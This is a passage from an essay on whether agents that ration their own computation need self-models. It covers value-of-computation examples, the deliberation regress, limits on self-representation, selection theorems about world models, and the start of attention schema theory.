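Without the simulation, both actions have an expected payoff of 0.5. With it, the agent sees a success or a failure with equal probability. A success raises its estimate of the success rate to 2/3, so it takes the unknown action. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, so it takes the safe one. Its expected payoff is

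$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{7}{12},$$

which is 1/12, or about 0.083, more than before. If the simulation costs 0.06, it is worth running, with a value of about 0.023.

Allowing more than one simulation would not change the agent's decision when each one reduces its utility by this much. Hay and colleagues prove that after $n$ simulations the agent should stop if another would reduce its utility by at least $0.25/(n+3)$. For $n=0$ the threshold is 1/12, so an agent that would lose more than this per simulation should never start, however many it could run. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.06, the agent should run one and then act.

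The whole solution fits in a table:

| Result so far | Estimated success rate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | Simulate |
| One success | 2/3 | Take the unknown action |
| One failure | 1/3 | Take the safe action |

An agent that follows this table metareasons perfectly, though no part of it predicts how a simulation would change its beliefs. It looks up only its evidence about the unknown action. The entry "one success" would be the same if somebody had given the agent the result, and so would the right choice, so the entry need not be treated as a record that the agent itself ran a simulation.

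Whoever computed the table used a model of how thinking changes beliefs. The estimates of 2/3 and 1/3, and the equal chances of reaching them, came from the transitions of the metalevel decision process. But this work can be done before the agent runs. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, observe that discussions of metareasoning typically describe the optimal solution and neglect how evolution, development or the agent itself finds it. An agent could also learn the table by trial and error, without anyone modelling its thinking. So the apparent need for a predictive self-model comes from the theorist's derivation, and the agent itself doesn't need one, at least in problems small enough to tabulate.

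### When the table gets too big

Most problems are larger than that. With one unknown action and up to 24 simulations, there are 325 possible combinations of successes and failures. With five unknown actions, there are about 131 million. The number of states grows further when the computations are steps in a plan, because the agent's state then includes which parts of the plan it has worked out. Godara and Alemán find that the number of states in their planning problem grows exponentially with both the number of rounds and the number of options. Some of this difficulty is inherent in metareasoning. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning for a general class of problems.

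The usual shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last. If $B_1$ stands for the agent's beliefs after that one computation, its one-step value is

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c,b) = \mathbb{E}[U(B_1)] - U(b) - \text{cost}(c).$$

This is much easier to calculate. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours running some computation, the optimal policy also continues computing. But an agent following the rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one result to change the agent's mind.

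The simulator shows how this happens. Suppose simulations cost only 0.01 each, the agent may run several, and the first was a success. Its estimate is now 2/3. One more simulation can't improve its choice, because even a failure would only lower the estimate to 1/2, level with the safe action. The one-step value is therefore $-0.01$, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops. But if the second simulation failed, a third would be worth 0.05 before its cost. The chance of that failure is 1/3, so a plan to simulate again, and once more if that fails, gains 1/60 at an expected cost of 0.0133. The plan is worth about 0.003, so an optimal agent would continue.

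Shortcuts of this sort can still work well in practice. Hay and colleagues added estimates of the value of information to a program that plays Go by simulating games. The original program chose its simulations with a method designed for gambling, where every bad bet loses money, so it avoided simulating moves that looked poor. But a simulated loss takes only time, and it may be informative. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, the modified program won 64 percent of its games against the original.

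Callaway and colleagues had a program learn how to choose its computations. They noticed that the value of thinking, before subtracting its cost, lies between the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of perfect information, which are both fairly easy to calculate. In the simulator example these are 1/12 and 1/8. Their method takes a weighted mixture of such quantities, subtracts a multiple of the cost, and adjusts the weights through practice. On problems with two to five unknown actions, they report that the learned policy scored 0.6535 on average, or 99.1 percent of the optimal 0.6596. The one-step rule scored 0.60. A standard deep-learning method, which had to learn the value of each computation from experience alone, scored 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice episodes, while the mixture needed about 10,000 to set its weights.

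That comparison is some evidence in favour of self-models. While the agent is running, part of the mixture calculates how one simulation would change the agent's beliefs, so the mixture contains a small predictive model of the agent's own thinking. Having this model built in seems to make good metareasoning much easier to learn. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and the optimal policy they were both measured against is itself a table. The comparison is therefore evidence about what helps a learner with limited practice, and it doesn't settle whether a better learner would need the model.

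### The broken simulator

So far, the agent has only needed to know about the unknown action. Now suppose its simulator is broken half the time and returns coin flips when broken. The agent can again run one simulation, which lowers its utility by 0.06.

If the agent can't tell whether the simulator is broken, a reported success is weaker evidence. The report is equally likely to have come from a working simulator, which would justify an estimate of 2/3, or from a coin flip, which would leave it at 1/2, so the agent's new estimate is the average, 7/12. The simulation now raises its expected payoff by only 1/24, or about 0.042. That is less than the cost, so the agent should take either action without simulating.

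If the agent *can* tell when the simulator works, it simulates only then, for a net gain of 0.023. The simulator works half the time, so the average gain is about 0.012.

| Situation | Best policy | Expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator always works | Simulate | 0.523 |
| Broken half the time, agent can tell | Simulate only when it works | 0.512 |
| Broken half the time, agent can't tell | Never simulate | 0.500 |

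Knowing its own condition is therefore worth 0.012 to this agent. Without that knowledge, no policy can do better than 0.500. Xu and colleagues' bound on archiving mistakes likewise applies to every policy.

Self-knowledge helps only because running a simulation reduces the agent's payoff. If simulations didn't reduce it, an agent without self-knowledge would lose nothing by running one anyway and trusting it half as much. If each simulation reduced the payoff by more than 1/12, no agent would run one, with or without self-knowledge. Self-knowledge adds the most, 1/48 or about 0.021, when each simulation reduces the payoff by 1/24.

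This knowledge is a single bit. A warning light on the simulator and a table with separate rows for "light on" and "light off" would be enough, so the knowledge belongs to the lowest grade, a signal. As with the buffer, the calculation is the same whether or not the simulator belongs to the agent. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a paper on decisions with costly computation, formalizes this point by treating the fact that a program is a good algorithm for the problem as an event like any other. Learning that fact therefore has an ordinary value of information.

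An agent without a warning light might test its simulator on an action that always succeeds. A working simulator will pass, and a broken one will pass half the time. After one pass, the probability that the simulator works rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the gain from simulating the unknown action is then 1/18, or 0.056, which is still less than the 0.06 penalty for running a simulation. After two passes the gain is 0.067, which exceeds the penalty. But if each test carries the same penalty as a simulation, two tests lose the agent 0.12, ten times what it would gain from perfect knowledge of the simulator's condition, so acquiring self-knowledge is worthwhile here only if the penalty for it is close to zero.

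Besides broken equipment, an agent's choice of computations can depend on other facts about its own condition, such as how close it is to a deadline. Hay and colleagues would include a deadline by adding the time or the total cost so far to the state. The agent that has seen one success, with a cost of 0.01 per simulation, should continue if it has at least two simulations left. If it has only one left, that simulation can't improve its choice and would waste 0.01. The agent therefore has to know whether it has more than one simulation left, which is a very rough estimate of its own resources.

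Without a deadline, by contrast, it may not matter how long the agent has already been thinking. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the unknown action's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, and only the difference between the number of successes and failures seen so far matters. If the two are equal after 200 simulations, the agent is in the same position as at the start and should make the same choice, so a record of its past effort would not help it. It might therefore use more computation than the decision could justify, even though it was right to continue at every step.

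The calculation therefore has to include the agent's state when that state affects what computations will achieve, what resources they will use or which ones are available. This is an inference from the form of the decision process and a few examples, and Hay and colleagues don't discuss self-models.

### The regress

Choosing a computation is also a computation, so it seems an agent should also choose how to choose. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement ($D_0$). Since deliberation takes time and effort, the person also has to decide how to deliberate, which gives a larger problem, $D_1$. There are different ways to make that decision too, which gives $D_2$, and so on. An agent that had to reason through every level before acting would never act. If each level also needed a model of the level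 below, the agent would need infinitely many models.

In practice the regress stops wherever somebody builds a level that doesn't deliberate. The table for the simulator is such a level, because looking up an entry takes a short, fixed time and nothing decides whether to do it. The learned policy of Callaway and colleagues does more arithmetic, but it also runs the same way every time.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, count the cost of the upper levels explicitly. They divide the total time into three parts,

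$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm},$$

where $t_e$ is the time spent solving the problem, $t_m$ the time spent planning how to solve it, and $t_{mm}$ the time spent working out the best division between the other two. The regress ends at $t_{mm}$ because, for problems with a suitable mathematical form, a formula gives the answer in a small constant time.

In their simplest case the agent only has to decide when to stop. A perfect answer is worth 1, and after $t$ seconds the agent has an answer of quality $1 - e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the speed at which it improves. If every second costs $p$, the best time to stop is

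$$t^* = \frac{\ln(r/p)}{r}.$$

For $r = 0.1$ and $p = 0.04$, the best time is 9.16 seconds, and the answer is worth 0.23 after subtracting the penalty for time. Doubling the penalty rate $p$ to 0.08 cuts the best time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allow a hundredth of a second for applying the formula.

Planning can increase $r$. Suppose the agent wants an answer of quality 0.9, which takes 23 seconds at $r = 0.1$, and each second of planning raises $r$ by 0.01. It should spend about 5 seconds planning and 15 solving, which saves more than 2.5 seconds. If planning raised $r$ by less than about 0.004 per second, the agent shouldn't plan.

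$r$ measures how fast the agent's own problem-solving improves an answer, so unlike the success rate of an action, it is a fact about the agent. An agent that applies the formula therefore uses an estimate of itself, and an agent whose speed varies from problem to problem would have to update that estimate. The estimate needn't be good. If each second of computation subtracts 0.04 from the payoff, an agent that thinks it is twice as fast as it is would stop after about 8 seconds and lose less than 0.003.

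This reply works only when such a formula is available. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, warn that the metalevel problem is often harder than the problem it is meant to help solve. They propose looking for the *program* that would do best over all the situations an agent will face, given the machine it runs on, rather than the best deliberation in each situation. They call such a program bounded optimal. A designer who finds one has already accounted for the time and other resources that thinking uses, including those used by metareasoning, so the agent would not do better by reasoning at a further level. The best program might contain a lot of metareasoning or none.

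Russell and Subramanian also show that extra speed can sometimes make up for information an agent lacks. Their example is a program that must have an answer ready by an unknown deadline. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another, and returns its best result when it receives a signal that time is up. The program has no estimate of how much time is left, but on a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines.

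Sezener makes a similar point by analogy with training neural networks. Random changes to a network are quick to compute but seldom help, while Newton's method finds an excellent next step but needs a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent usually works best, taking many quick steps in roughly the right direction. Similarly, some metareasoning is often better than either none or perfect metareasoning.

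Philosophers and economists have sought solutions that don't cut the hierarchy off at a chosen level. Some prove that the sequence of problems converges to a limit and say the agent should do what is best at that limit. Thorstad doubts that bounded agents face anything like these limits, and cites one result in which a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation always leads to the same action, whatever the evidence. Others suggest that the agent stop at some level and accept whatever is good enough. Thorstad objects that the agent would still have to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to examine its options, and could deliberate about both.

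Thorstad notes in a footnote that the hierarchy describes the problem an agent faces and makes no claim about how the agent must represent it. The regress therefore doesn't show that an agent needs a hierarchy of self-models. If anything, the practical replies to the regress suggest that it doesn't, because each ends with a top level that runs without a further level choosing it, and the agent doesn't need to model that top level.

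### Why a self-model has to be incomplete

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. It argues that an agent cannot have a complete model of itself, including the top level, because a fully detailed model would have to be as big as the agent.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 100 of them for a self-model. The memory can be in $2^{1000}$ states but the self-model in only $2^{100}$, so on average each state of the model has to stand for $2^{900}$ states of the memory. This assumes that the rest of the memory can vary freely. If most of it never changed, a small model could keep track of everything that did.

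The argument is also consistent with an agent knowing its own program, since a program can contain a complete copy of its source code. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique themselves to construct agents that reason about their own choices. But an agent that knows its program may still not know what the program will conclude, and the obvious way to find out is to run it, which takes as long as thinking does. If the agent could predict with little effort exactly what a computation would return, it would have no reason to run the computation. Metareasoning therefore needs probabilities for the results of thinking. The simulation in the example is worth 1/12 because the agent doesn't know whether it will return a success.

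Self-reference creates another problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately follow a different route. No accurate map is possible, however much paper the mapmaker has. The same problem arises if an agent consults a prediction of its own choice and then does the opposite.

Chris Fields, James Glazebrook and Michael Levin derive a related limit from physics in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024). They consider any finite system that exchanges information with its surroundings across a boundary. To measure something meaningfully, the system needs internal machinery that acts as a standard, as a metre stick does for length. Describing this machinery takes more bits than the machinery can read, so the system can't use it to determine the machinery's own size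 or complete behaviour. Having one part of the system observe another doesn't help, because each part can observe the other only from outside. For non-quantum systems, an older theorem by Moore shows that no finite series of tests can determine what an unknown device does. Fields and his co-authors conclude that adding more meta levels can never make a system's representation of itself complete.

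In the broken simulator example, if the simulator can only either work or flip coins, the probability that it works after $n$ passed tests is $2^n/(2^n+1)$. This never reaches 1, but after ten tests it is above 0.999, which is high enough for any of the choices above. If the agent has to allow for every conceivable fault, it can be less certain, because a simulator that first fails on its eleventh run would pass the same ten tests.

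Some conclusions in the 2024 paper sound stronger than this, such as the claim that no component of a system can deterministically control the behaviour of another. The three-state counter described earlier seems to contradict that claim, since it controls its buffer without error if the two start in step. But the theorem is probably about what a component can establish by observation, and the counter never establishes that it matches the buffer, because an engineer arranged that in advance. Fields and his co-authors say their results allow a system to have a model of itself, and allow a meta level to use that model when it acts on the object level. The results rule out a complete self-model that the system builds or tests entirely from its own observations.

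If controlling its own computation forces an agent to have a self-model, that model can only be partial. As in Wentworth's theorem, how much the model has to distinguish depends on how varied the agent's choices are.

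## What competence at many tasks requires an agent to represent

Several recent selection theorems also link what an agent must represent to the variety of its choices. A selection theorem is a proof that good performance on a stated class of tasks requires a certain internal structure. Most of these theorems measure performance by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. They concern an agent's knowledge of its environment, so applying them to the agent's own computation requires a further argument.

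### A model recovered from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states. Each action leads from the current state to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They assume that the agent sees the current state, doesn't act at random, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

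Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines an approximation of every transition probability. They call these approximations a world model. Anyone who can observe which action the agent would choose for each goal can calculate them without looking inside the agent.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens half the time a robot pushes it. The robot achieves its goal if it turns left first and the door then opens at most $k$ times in 25 pushes, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than $k$ times. The robot should turn right if $k$ is 3 and left if $k$ is 20, so it has to switch somewhere in between.

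The value of $k$ at which the robot switches from right to left gives an estimate of the probability. When $k$ is 11, turning right can succeed with probability 0.655 and turning left with probability 0.345. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to turn right, because 0.345 is less than nine tenths of 0.655. When $k$ is 12, the two turns are equally likely to succeed, so it may turn either way. From 13 onwards it has to turn left. The first left turn is therefore at 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

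For any true probability $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each push adds two sub-goals, reaching the door to push it and then getting the required outcome, and the first turn adds one more. So 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.105. It is looser than the 0.02 in the example because it has to cover every possible $p$ and $\delta$.

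Greater depth can make up for unreliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has the same bound of 0.105 if it maintains that rate up to depth 451. Rare events are harder to estimate. If a door opens once in a hundred pushes, the bound at depth 51 is 0.021, so the estimate may not distinguish it from a door that never opens.

The assumption that an agent is competent at *every* goal up to some depth is very strong. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a suboptimal agent always responds the same way to a given state and goal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for all goals at all depths. But the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small set of either-or goals for each transition. Lu and colleagues build on this to certify an agent's model one transition at a time. They also point out that an agent can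 succeed at its tasks even if its model of everything irrelevant to them is completely wrong.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that broke the assumption, trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In this small environment, at least, the method worked with agents that did well only on average.

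### Short-sighted agents, random agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern only the next step. A robot that has to open a door in one step needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely either is. Even if the robot is optimal at all such goals, we can't infer useful bounds on any transition probability from its choices.

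Randomness in an agent's choices makes the model harder to recover. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever it faces an either-or goal can succeed at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the probabilities are, so its choices give no information about those probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a failure rate below one half rules out this strategy. The guarantee is still weaker than for agents that never act at random, and for the door, the bound on the error rises from 0.105 to 0.189.

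Much simpler goals also suffice. About 17 million sequences of outcomes satisfy "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes", but Cifuentes uses goals that only two sequences satisfy, such as three openings in a row or five failures in a row. The agent's preference between the two sequences shows whether $p^3$ or $(1-p)^5$ is larger, and enough such comparisons determine $p$. For agents that don't act at random, the error shrinks faster with depth than the original bound does.

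Cifuentes then extends the theorem to agents that can't see the current state. It holds even for an agent to which all states look alike, and which therefore can't tell whether it has achieved its goal, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent needs the probabilities to make the right first choice, and after that it can wander at random until it has happened to push the door 25 times. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the probabilities. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if taking longer carried a penalty, because wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

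### Bets and what memory cannot merge

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from simpler tasks, in which the agent bets yes or no on whether an event will happen if it carries out a given series of actions. The agent succeeds if it is right. The margin of a bet is the distance between the event's probability and one half. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. Nayebi requires low regret only on average over many bets, and allows random behaviour and hidden states.

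If an event has a probability of 0.75, the margin is 0.25. Betting against it succeeds a quarter of the time instead of three quarters, for a regret of 2/3. In general, a wrong bet with a margin of at least $\gamma$ has a regret of at least

$$c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

If an agent's average regret is 0.05, then at most 7.5 percent of all its bets can be wrong bets with margins of 0.25 or more, so it has to bet correctly in nearly all the clear cases.

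An agent can choose the right side of a bet without knowing the exact probability, because it should bet yes whether the probability is 60 or 90 percent. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to such bets can leave the probabilities undetermined. An experimenter can estimate them by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 65 percent lottery but not to a 75 percent lottery, it acts as though the event's probability is about 70 percent. With ten lotteries, from 5 to 95 percent, and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error of these estimates is at most 15 percentage points.

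A lottery can force an agent to know a probability with only one decision, so long-term goals aren't necessary for this. Both the lotteries and the repeated pushes in the 2025 proof make the agent compare the probability with many thresholds. In Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem, varying what the agent gives up for a check has the same effect.

Nayebi's theorem about memory concerns pairs of histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. For example, a delivery robot at a dock has to bet on whether it will get across within the hour. The probability is 0.75 when the ferry is on its summer timetable and 0.25 when it is on its winter one. The dock looks the same every day, but the robot could have learned which timetable applies from notices it passed earlier.

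If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it will bet the same way in both. Always betting yes gives it a regret of zero in summer and 2/3 in winter, or 1/3 on average. Always betting no gives the same average, and so does any mixture. If a fraction $q$ of all cases are of this kind, the agent's average regret $\bar\delta$ satisfies

$$\bar\delta \ge \frac{q\,c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

With a margin of 0.25 and 30 percent of cases merged, the regret is at least $0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.1$, even with perfect bets in the other 70 percent.

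The timetable is an example of a hidden regime, a background condition the agent can't currently observe but that changes which bets are good. According to a corollary, the agent's memory must distinguish regimes wherever they reverse a clear bet, as its regret approaches zero. Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to the signals that regulate an animal's body and to emotions, which also influence many decisions at once. Nayebi takes no position on whether such a system feels anything.

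Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove something similar for ordinary actions. Their agent acts in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in a state that looks the same in both, and any nearly optimal agent is likely to reach that state, then the agent's memory there must differ between the environments. Suppose the agent is certain to reach the state, and a wrong action there loses half a point. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, an agent that is always within 0.05 points of the best must have memories that differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the same distribution of memories and 1 means no overlap. But if some action is good in both environments, the agent may not need to distinguish them. Yamin and colleagues stress that an agent can distinguish two environments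 without having a model of how either one works. To have such a model, its memory must be good enough to predict how well it would do at additional goals that test single steps.

### Treating the agent's computation as its environment

None of these theorems requires the environment to be outside the agent's own hardware. Suppose an assistant proves lemmas for a mathematician, and one of its computations is a search that runs for a minute and finds a proof for half of the lemmas. This search can replace the door. The state is "no proof yet", the action is to run the search, and the next state is either "proof found" or "no proof found". The probability of 0.5 is partly a fact about the assistant, since a better search would succeed more often on the same lemmas.

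If the theorem by Richens and colleagues applies, and the assistant does well at either-or goals about how often its search succeeds, then one can infer the search's probability of success from the assistant's choices to within 0.105. That information would be a self-model of the third grade, a predictive model, because it concerns what one of the assistant's own computations will do. This is an inference, because Richens and colleagues don't consider agents that choose among their own computations. It depends on the theorem's assumptions, several of which fit this case badly.

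The assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other fits computation worst. In the metalevel decision process that Hay and colleagues defined, stopping to act is final. Even before it stops, an agent that has seen one result can't return to having seen none. The proof needs these returns because the agent has to make the same attempt many times. New tasks provide them to some extent, because the assistant starts again with each lemma. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the 2025 result to agents that can't fully observe their environment, which restarts between episodes. The restarts allow repeated probing, and imperfect ones add only a small, bounded error. Applying the result to computation is therefore more plausible for an agent that handles many separate tasks than for one with a single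 long task.

Another problem is that repeating a computation on the same input often gives the same result. If the search has no random element and fails on a lemma, it will fail on that lemma the next 24 times too. The 25 attempts therefore have to use different lemmas of similar difficulty.

The transition probabilities also have to stay fixed, but learning changes them. If practice raises the assistant's success rate from 0.4 to 0.6 over the 25 attempts, there is no single probability to recover. One could include the assistant's present skill in the description of its state, so that the probabilities would be fixed again. But then the assistant could no longer return to its earlier states, because it can't easily unlearn what it has learned. (An agent that deliberately rewrites itself is a separate case. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that complete control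 over one's own source text requires a complete self-description, but choosing what to compute doesn't require such control.)

Under full observation, the agent sees its current state, including the state of its computation. The 2025 theorem therefore assumes the first two grades of self-representation, and any model it forces the agent to have is a model of how that state changes. The extension by Cifuentes removes the assumption of full observation, but only for goals stated in terms of the true internal states, whereas a mathematician who wants proofs by noon sets goals in terms of results. The extension also assumes that taking longer carries no penalty, but that penalty is the main reason agents have to ration computation.

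Finally, ordinary users don't ask an assistant to make its search succeed at most 12 times in 25, but they may ask for something close. Suppose the mathematician offers batches of 25 lemmas, and the assistant must either promise more than $k$ proofs by morning or pass the batch to a colleague. If $k$ varies from batch to batch, and the assistant bears the loss when it misjudges, it faces much the same thresholds as the robot at the door.

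### The agent's own condition as a hidden regime

The memory theorem is easier to apply. Suppose the assistant answers questions from an index of its old notes, and on some days a fault has damaged the index. Its answers are right with probability 0.75 when the index is sound and 0.25 when it is damaged. Before each answer, the user asks the assistant to bet on whether the answer will be right. The question looks the same every day, but on days when the index is damaged, the notes have contradicted other files the assistant has read.

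These numbers match the robot's at the dock, so the result is the same. If the assistant's memory fails to separate the two conditions in 30 percent of cases, its average regret is at least 0.1. The state of an agent's hardware, the quality of its memory and the reliability of its reasoning can all be hidden regimes in this sense. Nayebi doesn't give such examples, so this too is an inference. It needs fewer assumptions than the previous one, because the proof doesn't require the agent to return to earlier states and the fault may come and go.

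It does require that the report not affect the outcome. A robot's bet doesn't affect the ferry, but an assistant that has a minute to find a proof and spends ten seconds judging its chances has only fifty seconds left to search. The assumption is reasonable only if making the report uses a negligible share of the agent's resources.

The theorem also applies only when the two histories end with the same observation. Like Wentworth's, it therefore doesn't require an agent to remember what it can look up. For example, if a warning light shows whether the index is damaged, the theorem doesn't require the agent to remember this.

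The conclusion is weaker than the one about the lemma search. Yes-or-no bets require only that the assistant's memory carry a signal that differs between good and bad days. If the assistant must also choose between its own answer and alternatives of varying reliability, good decisions depend on the probability that its answer is right, and its choices reveal an estimate of that probability. As with the buffer and the simulator, neither task requires the assistant to represent the index as its own.

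### Which distinctions an agent needs

An agent with a single fixed objective needs much less information. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that maximises one reward in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. They assume that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely before anyone observes the agent, and prove that learning the best policy then provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. For three states and two actions, that is 3 bits, while fully describing the environment takes 12 independent probabilities.

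By analogy, an agent that always pursues the same objective, and only chooses between thinking further and stopping, needs a policy of about one bit for each state of its computation. The table for the simulator in the previous section was a policy of this kind. A fixed objective can still force the agent to track hidden regimes, since one bet with opposite answers is enough for the memory theorem. But it doesn't provide the range of thresholds that would force the agent to know probabilities.

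If the application to computation is right, an agent's tasks force it to distinguish two conditions of its own only when its best choice depends on which one it is in. Suppose an assistant reads either 10 or 20 pages an hour, depending on how busy its server is. If every job is 100 pages due in a day, it should accept every job and doesn't need to know its speed. If a 100-page job is due in seven hours, it should accept only at the higher speed, so it has to know which speed applies. If deadlines and speeds both vary freely, it needs an accurate estimate of its speed. Nayebi makes the general point that theorems of this type can't force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

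The converse also holds. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), which studies language-model agents with limited memory, gives an exact condition for when an agent can safely forget a difference between histories. For a given question, a set of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if and only if one action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every history in the set, however much the histories differ in other respects.

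This condition can leave open which distinctions an agent makes. Suppose an assistant can answer from its notes, reread the original file or ask the user, and exactly one of the three has stopped working, so either of the others is a good choice. Any two of the possible faults share a good response, such as asking the user when either the notes or the file is unavailable, but no response works for all three. The assistant therefore needs at least two memory states, and two are enough. One assistant might treat broken notes and a missing file as the same condition, while another, equally good, groups the missing file with an absent user. The tasks force each assistant to represent something about its own condition, but they don't determine what.

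An agent also will not necessarily find a good way to divide up its histories. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* proves that deciding whether a given number of memory states can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Training may therefore produce an agent that misses useful distinctions between histories.

### Whether recoverable information is a representation

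Someone might accept all these theorems and still deny that the agent represents the probabilities, because the person querying the agent is the one who calculates them from its choices. For example, a table could store the robot's first turn for each of the 26 values of $k$. The stored turn would switch from right to left at $k = 12$ or $13$, and an observer could calculate from this that the door opens about half the time. But no entry in the table stands for one half, and the robot couldn't use the table to work out how many pushes it will need on average.

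Larger environments don't immediately rule out such a table. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions. At 26 one-bit entries per transition, the table has 52,000 entries, or 6.5 kilobytes. The robot would also need directions from each state to every other. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, and doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about what form the information takes.

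There are good replies to part of this objection. Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs to a doorstop, but the model isn't trivial in the way those beliefs are. A robot facing a door that opens 80 percent of the time would need a different table, so somebody or something must have put information about the door into the robot. Richens and colleagues add that a network computes its policy from its internal activity, so the information must be inside the network. These replies show that the agent contains the information, but not that it is explicit or available for new purposes.

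The best argument that the agent's model is explicit rests on the number of possible goals, which grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. No realistic memory could hold a separate answer for each goal, so an agent that is competent at all of them has to calculate its answers from something more compact, and a model it can use for planning is an obvious candidate. But this argument assumes an agent with far broader competence than the proofs do, since they work with small sets of goals, for which a table of answers is enough. The theorems don't show that a broadly competent agent's compact store of information takes the form of a model.

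Researchers can try to settle the matter for a particular network by intervening on its internal activity, as Li and colleagues propose. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular if the aim is to prove that the agent has a world model, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to the intervention is nearly the same as assuming it already has a causal model. This warning applies less when the aim is only to test whether a particular piece of information influences a choice.

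For the agent's own condition, the objection matters less to the memory theorem than to the theorem about transition probabilities, because the memory theorem requires a difference inside the agent. The assistant's memory must be in a different state when the index is damaged than when the index is sound, and that difference must change the assistant's bet. This satisfies the definition of a self-model at the lowest grade, but the assistant may still be unable to use the difference for anything else, such as explaining to the user why its answers have become worse.

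## The attention schema argument and its tests

Attention schema theory is a stronger claim than the memory theorem, but it covers only attention. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have developed the theory since 2011. They hold that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, because the model helps it control attention. Researchers have tested this version of the self-model argument in small neural networks.

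### The argument about control

*The attention schema theory*, the 2015 statement of the argument, describes attention as a competition among signals from the senses, memory and thought for the brain's limited processing. The winning signals have more influence on decisions and movements. A sudden flash can win on its strength alone, but the brain can also favour signals that matter for its current task, which psychologists call top-down control. The outcome changes from moment to moment, so it is hard to dispute the argument's first premise, that attention is complex and the brain has to control it.

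The second premise, that efficient control needs an internal model, rests on an analogy with the body. To grasp a cup, a brain could try out muscle forces and repeat the ones that worked. Or it could use a body schema, a model of the body's shape and current position, to work out which forces will bring the hand to the cup. People's mistakes suggest that brains use a schema. If the schema has the arm in the wrong place, the reach misses. People have trouble even holding an arm still when it is numb and out of sight. The schema is simplified, and it can adapt. Women who wore feathered hats, for example, learned to duck low enough to spare the feathers. An attention schema would do the same job for attention, describing where it is now and predicting where it will go and what will follow.

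The analogy between attention and an arm is weakest on whether control requires a model. The brain can lose signals about an arm's position because the arm is outside it, but the state of attention is already inside the brain, so whatever controls attention might be able to read that state when needed.

Some supporters also state the premise more strongly than others. The 2015 paper's summary says a model improves top-down control, while Wilterson and Graziano write that any good controller requires one. Only the second claim would make a self-model unavoidable.

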